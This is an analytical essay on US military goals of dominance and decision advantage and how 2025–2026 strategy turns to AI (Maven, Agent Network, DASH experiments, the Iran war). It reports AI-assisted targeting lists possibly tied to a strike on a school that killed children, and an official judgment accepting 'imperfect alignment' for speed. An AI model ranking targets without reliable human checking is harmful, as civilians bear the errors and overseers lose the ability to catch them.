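# Full-spectrum dominance and decision advantage as goals for military AI

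## What full-spectrum dominance and decision advantage mean

Full-spectrum dominance and decision advantage are two goals of the United States military. Full-spectrum dominance, a phrase from the 1990s, means the ability to defeat any adversary and control any situation, in missions ranging from major wars to relief operations. Decision advantage means deciding better and faster than an opponent. It grew out of the older goal, and American defense officials now use it as a main argument for artificial intelligence (AI). Official documents define both terms more than once, and the definitions disagree on points that matter for judging whether a military has reached either goal.

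### Dominance as the Joint Chiefs defined it

The phrase "full spectrum dominance" appears as early as 1996 in *Joint Vision 2010*, which General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued as a common guide for the armed services. The "spectrum" is the range of military operations, from humanitarian assistance through peacekeeping to the most intense combat. The Joint Chiefs wanted forces that could dominate all of it.

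Four years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2020* (2000) formally defined full-spectrum dominance as the ability of US forces, alone or with partners, to "defeat any adversary and control any situation" in every kind of operation. These include nuclear deterrence, regional wars, peacekeeping and help to civil authorities at home. The definition also implies "access to and freedom to operate in all domains", which the Joint Chiefs listed as space, sea, land, air and information. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, the playwright Harold Pinter described full-spectrum dominance as "control of land, sea, air and space and all attendant resources". That goes further than *Joint Vision 2020*, which includes freedom to operate in the domains but not control of resources.

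Four "operational concepts" were together supposed to produce dominance. Dominant maneuver means getting widely dispersed forces into a better position than the enemy's, at a tempo the enemy cannot match. Precision engagement means finding a target, choosing the right way to act against it, judging the result and striking again if necessary. The action need not involve weapons; the Joint Chiefs gave a psychological operation as one example. Focused logistics gets the right people and supplies to the right place on time, and full dimensional protection keeps the force safe enough to do its job "with an acceptable degree of risk".

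The four concepts rest on a chain of reasoning that reappears in later documents on AI. It starts with information superiority, the ability to collect, process and distribute information without interruption while exploiting or denying an enemy's ability to do the same. The force then has to turn superior information into superior knowledge, for example by recognizing that a ship tracked on radar is a blockade runner. Superior knowledge should lead to decision superiority, meaning "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". Such decisions let the force get full value from the four concepts, and so dominate.

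The Joint Chiefs qualified nearly every step of this reasoning. Information superiority, they wrote, is "transitory in nature", so a force must keep re-creating it. It does not remove the fog of war, meaning a commander's uncertainty in battle, and information systems add some uncertainty of their own. Information superiority also does not automatically produce decision superiority, which depends just as much on organization, doctrine, training and command arrangements. The Joint Chiefs expected rivals to buy much of the same technology on the commercial market and to look for ways of fighting that avoid American strengths. They called such asymmetric methods "perhaps the most serious danger" the country faced in the near term. In 1996 they had already predicted that the pursuit of information superiority would "invite resourceful enemy attacks on our information systems".

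If the advantage in information is temporary and rivals can buy most of the equipment, a force has to win its dominance repeatedly. The goal is also impossible to verify because it covers "any adversary" and "any situation". A force could win many times and still lose to the next adversary, which would show that it did not have full-spectrum dominance.

### From dominance to superiority

The phrase "full-spectrum dominance" continued to appear in joint documents, including a section title of the Joint Staff's *An Evolving Joint Perspective* (2003) and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy* (2004). In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Operations* (2006), the central manual for how the services fight together, "dominate" is one of six phases of a campaign. It comes after shaping the situation, deterring the enemy and seizing the initiative, and before stabilizing the country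 and enabling civil authority. The manual warns that planners who concentrate on combat in the dominate phase may neglect the two phases that follow.

Joint doctrine later replaced "full-spectrum dominance" with "full-spectrum superiority". The Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, in an edition with amendments up to October 2009, defines the newer term as the cumulative effect of dominance in the air, on land, at sea, in space and in the information environment, including cyberspace, that allows joint operations to proceed "without effective opposition or prohibitive interference". The edition's base text dates from April 2001, so we can't tell from it when the entry was added. Judging by the wording of the 2003 and 2004 documents, joint doctrine probably adopted the new term between 2004 and 2009.

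Superiority is a lower bar than dominance, because an enemy may still interfere as long as it does not stop the operation. Superiority is hardly easier to measure, though. According to Breaking Defense's *New joint force space doctrine clarifies Space Command's offensive, defensive ops* (2023), officers drafting joint space doctrine tried to define "space superiority" and found that determining when a force has achieved it is "a complex task and one without a static answer".

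### The OODA loop

Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces the theory behind decision superiority's emphasis on speed to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea and who developed the model from the 1970s onward. Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a loop of four steps, known as the OODA loop: the pilot observes the situation, orients (makes sense of it in light of training, experience and culture), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again.

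Suppose pilot A needs 4 seconds for a full loop, pilot B needs 10, and both take their first look at second 0. A acts at seconds 4 and 8. B acts at second 10 based on what B saw at second 0, but A has changed the situation twice since then. Over a longer fight, A makes an average of 2.5 moves during each of B's loops. In general, if the loops take T_A and T_B seconds, B's information is out of date by an average of T_B/T_A moves whenever B acts.

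This arithmetic gives B a steady handicap, since B takes a fresh look at the start of every loop. In the usual account of the theory, the handicap grows. Breaking Defense's *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'* describes the faster side gaining "a compounding advantage over time" until the slower one loses touch with reality. Compounding requires an extra assumption, such as the one in *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (2024) by Brian Price, who teaches at the Air Force's Air Command and Staff College. Price holds that a well-timed action forces the opponent to restart the loop. Under that assumption, B begins at second 0, starts over when it sees A's move at second 4, starts over again when it sees the next move at second 8, and never gets to act.

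Real opponents presumably fall between the two versions. A pilot with outdated information can still do something useful, and not every enemy move is worth restarting the decision for. Boyd gave more weight to orientation than to speed. A can also improve the ratio in two ways, by shortening T_A or by jamming or deceiving B to lengthen T_B. Price finds the second approach in a 2018 Army pamphlet on future operations, in which the advantage comes mainly from attacking the enemy's ability to think.

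### Competing definitions of decision advantage

Senior officers adopted the phrase "decision advantage" before anyone in the Defense Department had defined it. Price writes that they used it to describe the benefits they hoped to get from joint all-domain operations and from Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the effort to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services. An Air Force publication of November 2021 defined decision advantage as "the product of situational understanding" combined with an ability to protect and exchange information and to make and communicate decisions "by maintaining advantages in all domains". This definition is partly circular because it explains one advantage in terms of others. It also may not last, because according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-0, Operations*, AFDP 3-0 has taken in material from the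 2021 publication so that the Air Force can "eventually rescind" the earlier document.

The Army preferred the term "decision dominance". In March 2021, General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, defined it as a commander's ability to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively" than any opponent, but called this "a developing definition". A Breaking Defense reporter asked him whether it sounded like the Future Combat System, a program meant to let commanders "see first, understand first, act first" that the Army canceled in 2009. Murray answered that the Army had fixed the earlier program's requirements before anyone understood the technology, and that it was now experimenting first.

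The broadest version is in the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), whose subtitle is "Accelerating Decision Advantage". Here decision advantage is "a competitive condition" that five outcomes characterize:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace
- adaptive planning and use of forces
- "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result)
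- supply and support that hold up under strain
- "efficient enterprise business operations"

The last item looks out of place in a definition of military advantage. The department reasoned that decisions at the front depend on hundreds or thousands of others made in distant program offices. That is true, but including the item stretches the term so far that a faster purchasing system counts toward it.

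Price also quotes a definition from the intelligence field that is based on knowledge rather than speed. Under this definition, a decision-maker has the advantage by being better informed, especially when the opponent lacks the same insight or does not know what the decision-maker knows.

Price's main objection to the Air Force wording is that a decision gives no advantage until someone acts on it. Advantage comes from the initiative, which Price describes as the power to drive events so that the opponent has to respond. A chess player who wants to make one move but is forced to make another has lost the initiative. Price therefore proposes that decision advantage means having and recognizing the right information at the right time, so that timely decisions lead to actions that seize or keep the initiative. Price also doubts that any force can maintain advantages in all domains, and would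 settle for "key domains".

The objection is valid for the 2021 wording, which stops once someone has communicated the decision. It does not apply to the 2000 definition, in which decision superiority already meant decisions "arrived at and implemented" faster than an opponent can react. The Air Force left out implementation when it wrote its own version.

| Term | Source | What kind of thing it is | Speed | Quality | Action |
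| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision superiority | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2000 | Decisions | Yes | "Better" | Yes |
| Decision dominance | Murray, in Breaking Defense, 2021 | An ability | Yes | "More effectively" | Yes |
| Decision advantage | Air Force, 2021, in Price | A product | No | Understanding only | No |
| Decision advantage | Department of Defense, 2023 | A condition | For kill chains | For kill chains and awareness | For kill chains |
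| Decision advantage | Price, 2024 | Both condition and process | "Timely" | "Right information" | Yes |

### Condition or process

Price reports that military planners have argued over whether decision advantage is a condition or a process. Some define it as a condition, a blend of understanding and technology that makes good decisions possible. Others reply that this condition is worthless without concrete methods for turning understanding into plans and actions. One such method is the decision support matrix, in which staff officers write down before an operation which decisions the commander may face and what information would trigger each one, so that nobody has to work this out under fire. Price thinks JADC2 could automate much of this work, and concludes that a sound definition needs both the condition and the process.

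The confusion between a condition and a process is older than the term "decision advantage". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2004 strategy first listed decision superiority among the attributes of a force, then four pages later called it "the process of making decisions better and faster than an adversary". The Army has since defined a related term, "information advantage", as "a condition when a force holds the initiative" in understanding, decision making and the behavior of relevant actors (quoted in Stenson, 2023, *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information*). Army doctrine therefore already includes in information advantage the initiative that Price wants to include in decision advantage.

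A military can build, fund and inspect a process without looking at any opponent, but whether it has an advantage depends on what the opponent can do, which it may not know. An official who reports progress toward decision advantage could mean that the process has improved or that the military is closer to having an advantage, and only the second would help in a war.

### Two hard cases

A commander who decides in half the opponent's time but sends the reserves to the wrong valley has no decision advantage under the definition from 2000 or the Army's from 2021, because both require good decisions as well as fast ones. The Air Force's definition doesn't settle the case, because it mentions neither speed nor correctness, and a commander can understand a situation, communicate perfectly and still choose badly. Price's definition comes closest to counting the mistake as an advantage, because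 all its elements are present if the commander had the right information and the opponent now has to react to the move. Price does acknowledge that perfectly executed operations can fail under a flawed strategy, and names Afghanistan as an arguable example.

The definitions that require "better" decisions include no way to measure them. Results are a poor measure because luck affects them, and judging a decision by what the commander knew at the time takes a careful inquiry afterward. Speed is much easier to measure, so it is unsurprising that General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, cited a time when he wanted to show progress in 2021. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, he said that the Army had engaged targets in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes in an exercise the previous year. That measurement compares the Army with its own past. A claim to advantage would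 also need the enemy's time and some evidence that the targets were the right ones. The initiative is even harder to measure. Price likens it to momentum in sports and notes that a side can believe it has the initiative when it does not.

If both sides speed up by the same factor, neither gains an advantage under any definition that compares the two. If pilot A's loop falls from 4 seconds to 2 and pilot B's from 10 to 5, A still makes 2.5 moves for every one of B's. Both sides have spent money and effort, and each pilot has half as long to notice a mistake. Under the 2023 strategy's definition, the "competitive condition" is also unchanged, but both militaries could report faster kill chains and more efficient offices. Those outcomes are the easiest part of the definition to measure because they don't depend on the rival.

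Two neighboring states can both be secure from attack, and each may be safer because the other is, but they cannot both hold the same advantage over each other, such as deciding faster. One may be quicker and the other better informed, or one may lead at sea and the other on land, but only one can lead on any single measure at a given time. Price calls the initiative "a zero-sum, binary resource" because one side has it or neither does. Full-spectrum dominance rules out a second holder even more strictly, since two states that could each defeat any adversary would have to be able to defeat each other.

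## How US strategy makes AI the means to faster decisions

The Defense Department's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions: sense, make sense and act. Sensing means collecting and combining data from every domain. Making sense means working out from the data what the enemy is doing and will do next, and acting means reaching a decision and getting it to the forces. The scheme is close to Boyd's loop with deciding and acting merged into one step. The department later renamed the effort CJADC2, adding a C for "combined", to include allies.

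AI has a role in each function. The best-documented example is the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform that US forces used for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran.

### One target, step by step

Suppose an enemy crew parks a missile launcher in a field. A drone films it, a satellite photographs the field, and a listening post picks up the crew's radio. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how Maven handles such a target.

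**Sense.** The platform puts all the feeds on a single map. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. People could never watch all the footage themselves. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, therefore search the video and put a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst then checks the label, which is the first decision a person makes, and is supposed to notice if the object is really a fuel truck.

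**Make sense.** Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help work out why the launcher is there. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action, or candidate plans for a commander. In this example, a model might find that launchers appeared in the same field before each of the last three attacks.

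**Act.** An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher. The user compares their time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. The order to strike is the second and more serious human decision. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them.

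Most of the time saved comes before either decision. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. At that ratio, automating all the gathering would cut a 100-minute job to 3 minutes without shortening the analysis. Cukor's percentages are presumably rough, but whatever the exact share, once machines do all the gathering, the work can only get faster if people spend less time on analysis.

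CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is plausible for the gathering stage, but CSIS supports the claim with output figures and gives no error rates.

The 2022 summary describes one way past the human limit. The department expected AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that take effect when a specified event happens. For example, a commander might decide on Monday that the nearest battery may fire if a certain type of launcher raises its missile inside a certain area. If a launcher does so on Thursday, a person has still made the decision to fire, but three days earlier and without seeing the particular case.

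The department also relied on "mission command", which does not require AI. Under this method, subordinates who understand a senior commander's intent act on their own, including when the enemy has cut their communications.

### From decision advantage to "Military AI Dominance"

The official argument for AI in 2022 was that automation and AI would help US forces "act inside an adversary's decision cycle", which is almost unchanged from Boyd's theory. AI was one of several means, along with common data standards, secure networks and training.

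In its 2023 AI adoption strategy, the Department of Defense argued that AI would let leaders make better decisions faster, and that the resulting decision advantage would help deter China. It drew the requirements for AI as a pyramid, with good data at the base, analytics in the middle and "Responsible AI" at the top. Responsible AI meant designing and using AI in line with the department's ethical principles, and the department called sound testing and evaluation "imperative" for it. But the department was already impatient to deploy AI. It wanted to remove policy barriers, measure deployment times in hours or days, and manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment".

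The Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, changed the goal to "Military AI Dominance" in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the six-page memorandum on January 9. The military is to reach the new goal by becoming an "AI-first" force. The memorandum does not use the phrase "decision advantage". Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single accountable leader who reports progress every month. Users were to give the first demonstrations within six months, by July 9.

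| Area | Project | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-based simulation |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
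| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" instead of static postures |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Agent Network affects command decisions most directly. An agent is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task on its own. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the launch in June 2026. It describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". In the launcher example, the agents would find the launcher and bring the commander a set of plans without anyone having to open the map and ask questions.

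The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Hegseth's January description ranged "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so either the project became narrower or the department chose its words more carefully. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. One likely worry is that a commander who picks among four options does not control which options the agents left out.

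### "Speed Wins"

Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors so that the newest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The "blockers" he wanted to eliminate include obstacles in testing, certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring.

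These orders apply Boyd's theory to a different loop from JADC2, which was about how a commander gets from seeing a target to acting on it. The memorandum's "Speed Wins" section is mainly about the department's own loop of fielding a model, collecting feedback and updating the software. Hegseth called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" and wanted updates released "faster than the enemy can adapt".

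The two loops are only loosely connected. A force could receive every new model within a month and still take an hour to approve a strike. Frequent updates could also slow a commander down, since each new model may fail in ways the staff has not yet learned to spot. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but they argue that squeezing evaluation into 30 days defeats its own purpose because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

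"Speed Wins" also contains the judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "alignment". Among AI researchers, the word refers to whether a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Under that reading, the department accepts that it will field some systems that do not reliably do so. The word could also mean agreement among offices and policies, and Hegseth uses "aligns" this way elsewhere in the memorandum. The claim would then be much milder, roughly that the department should not wait until every office agrees.

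Under either reading, Hegseth did not estimate the two risks. The memorandum applies one judgment to models that draft travel orders and models that rank targets, but the comparison surely depends on the use. A flawed model that drafts travel orders does little harm, so waiting months to perfect it would be foolish. A flawed model that ranks targets can do much more harm, and the benefit of fielding it a month sooner depends on whether there is a war that month.

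The memorandum keeps the phrase "Responsible AI" but redefines it to mean models without ideological "tuning" and without vendors' limits on lawful military applications. Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use".

That demand soon made it harder to use the latest models. Anthropic's Claude was the language model in Maven, and CSIS reports that the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he could not simply switch on other models because classified systems "take a lot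 of work to integrate on". The 30-day target will probably be hardest to meet on classified networks, including those that run Maven.

### The Air Force strategy and Memorandum 11

The Department of the Air Force (2026) followed in April with its own *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which also covers the Space Force. The strategy adopts the new goal and is "fundamentally about securing AI dominance" in air and space. It describes AI as the key to "decision superiority", the Joint Chiefs' term from 2000. "Decision advantage" appears only in a footnote, in the title of the 2023 strategy.

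The Air Force gives a fuller account than Hegseth of how AI should improve decisions. It assigns AI a task at each step of Boyd's loop, including providing better context for orientation, the step Boyd thought most important. It follows Hegseth closely on safeguards. The board that governs its data and AI is to move from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal", and testers are to work "at the speed of war", gathering enough evidence for a quick fielding decision.

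President Donald Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "technological overmatch", a term it does not define. In military usage, overmatch means superiority so great that the opponent cannot respond effectively. The policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability.

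The assurance pillar comes closer to defining what Hegseth had left undefined. It requires all AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what the researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it. People need time to notice a fault and step in, and a staff that receives new options every few seconds has less of it.

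Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it, while requiring agencies to deploy new models within a month. They are partly right. The White House did give the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But no single office has to certify that a system meets the standard, and much of the supporting research depends on money that Congress may not provide. The one-month target comes from Hegseth's January memorandum; the June memorandum calls only for access "without delay".

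Observers disagree about how much the June memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it "a decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen see a smaller change. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, finds "more continuity than change", especially in the insistence that human commanders remain responsible. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the policy requires both speed and safeguards.

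Horowitz and Nguyen's reading of the text is more convincing. Horowitz adds that everything depends on whether officials carry it out. If so, the January orders may matter more than the text, because they gave a board the power to waive rules months before the testing methods were due.

### What had happened by December 2026

The White House gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the directive needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without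 announcing it.

Congress could settle part of the question itself. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If the provision became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

The pace-setting projects fell behind their own schedule. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the July deadline for first demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status. The second claim slightly overstates the silence, because the department had announced the launch of Agent Network in June. However, a launch is not a demonstration by users, and the announcement includes no results. GenAI.mil did grow. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join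 Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two more chatbots joined the service on August 31, almost eight months after the memorandum.

The Chief Digital and AI Office gained responsibilities, including oversight of Maven, which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved there in March. He also ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program with a lasting place in the budget. He gave the older reason, maintaining "our data-driven decision advantage" through CJADC2. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for fiscal year 2027. Yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and did not track progress toward specific goals. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio,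 2026) reported that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had only three of its ten posts filled in February 2026.

Hegseth's largest new initiative of the autumn relies less on decision speed. On September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement about large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which presumably means destroying things that cost more than the drones. The command should reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027.

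### What changed between 2000 and 2026

The scale of the ambition has hardly changed. The Joint Chiefs wanted to defeat "any adversary" in 2000, and the JADC2 summary added "at any time and in any place around the globe". In 2026 the White House promised an advantage over "any and all adversaries". The theory is also still that better information should produce better and faster decisions, and that those decisions should bring victory.

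In 2000 the Joint Chiefs called information superiority "transitory", but the 2023 strategy promised "enduring decision advantage", and Trump's memorandum promises an AI advantage that is "decisive and enduring". Neither explains why an advantage in AI should last longer than one in information, when much of the technology is commercial in both cases. Hegseth's view in January was closer to that of the Joint Chiefs, since he expected a race "for the foreseeable future", in which the United States would have to keep renewing its lead.

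The official reasons for haste changed several times. In 2022 the department said that adversaries had "closed many" American advantages and that the military had to "regain" decision advantage. The 2023 strategy cited rivals' declared plans to field AI. In January 2026 Hegseth wrote that the military had to "build on its lead". Three months later the Air Force said that threats had become "too fast, too numerous, and too complex" for people to manage alone. In his memorandum, Trump complains of bureaucracy at home and of competitors who use AI with little regard for human oversight.

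Some of these reasons support different choices. A country that is ahead could normally spend another month on testing at less risk than one that has lost its advantage. It may still have reason to hurry if its lead is shrinking quickly, but none of these documents gives a figure for how fast rivals are catching up.

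## Whether faster decisions give a military advantage

American strategy rests on the belief that the side that decides faster wins. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that measured how fast AI can produce plans. It is harder to determine whether faster plans win wars, and most of the evidence on that comes from the 2026 war with Iran.

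### The DASH experiments

DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, tested what the Air Force calls "match effectors", the step of choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one military team watched battle managers do this unaided, then spent two weeks building tools to help them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Their accuracy was "on par with human performance", so the title is wrong to claim a boost in accuracy.

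Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one tool's output. For one tool in the experiment, 70 percent of solutions were valid, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 solutions for each problem would be invalid. A commander therefore also needs software to rank the solutions, and would rarely look past the first few.

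DASH 3 followed in September with a harder task, writing whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that the machines needed less than a minute. That would be about 95 percent faster than 19 minutes, so the two speed figures probably refer to different comparisons.

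In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the gap between 48 and 97 percent. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People also worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked every spreadsheet in the briefing package beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real planning staffs to use.

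The published results also compare the best machine with typical human performance. They give no scores for the other tools, so a military that bought one of those might see a much smaller gain.

Some of these caveats also apply to war, since real commanders face unfamiliar problems under stress. Both sides in DASH 3 had received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but people forgot or misremembered details under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The result is good evidence that AI can help a tired staff draft plans from a reliable briefing, but weaker evidence about war, where the briefing may be wrong and an enemy is trying to make it wrong.

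### One step of thirteen

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff arrives at an executable plan. Speeding up one step shortens the whole process only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If all 13 steps took equal time, a tool that cut this one by 90 percent would reduce the total by about 7 percent, and a tool that did it instantly would reduce the total by less than 8 percent. At 19 minutes per step, the 90 percent cut would shorten the process from 4 hours 7 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

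The steps surely don't take equal time in practice. If generating plans took half the total time, the same tool would cut the total by 45 percent. The Air Force also hopes to build tools for the other 12 steps. But people have to check what a machine proposes, and in the equal-steps example, a commander who spent 17 minutes checking the plan would use up all the time the tool saved.

A 7 percent cut would shorten pilot A's 4-second loop in the earlier example to about 3.7 seconds, so A would make 2.7 moves during each of pilot B's loops instead of 2.5.

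### Tempo in the Iran campaign

Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to Tech Brew, identifying targets took 2,000 intelligence analysts in 2003 and apparently about 20 people in the Iran war.

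Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His wording is almost exactly the Joint Chiefs' definition of decision superiority from 2000. Craig Jones, a scholar of war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that the opening strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would have been almost impossible to carry out in that way without AI. Two people familiar with Maven's use told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that the faster pace also reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Their claim is the most relevant to decision advantage because it concerns the effect on the opponent, but they offered no measurements.

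The number of targets hit on the first day is a poor measure of decision speed, since much of the deciding happened before the war. American planners had kept target lists for Iran for decades, and the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" preparing new ones. Once a force has a list, the number of targets it can hit on the first day depends largely on its aircraft and missiles.

The pace then dropped. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, averaging about 410 a day after the first day. It averaged about 290 a day over the remaining 26 days. Kane and Chaudhry cite Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* for the claim that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in one day. If Maven had that capacity in the spring, the campaign used about 7 percent of it.

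Something other than finding targets must have limited the campaign, presumably the supply of weapons, aircraft and places worth bombing. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the war exposed the need for a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Finding targets faster is also of little use to a force that is running out of them, and by July Cooper had told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

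### Mistaken strikes

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the White House called all of the more than 13,000 targets legitimate, while news organizations documented the destruction of civilian facilities. The government does not appear to have published an error rate, but a rate of 1 percent would mean more than 130 wrong targets.

The worst known mistake came within hours of the first bombs, when a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two since about 2016. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues described the military's preliminary findings in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Officers at Central Command had created the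 coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school a military target. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error.

Later reporting complicated that account. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the change at the site in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not adequately supervised, but also calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor cites media reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

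The Pentagon could clear up much of this by releasing the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that lawmakers had called for this, but the findings were still secret in late November. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* covers a separate inquiry by experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council. They concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which is more consistent with a mislabeled target than a stray missile. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected their report.

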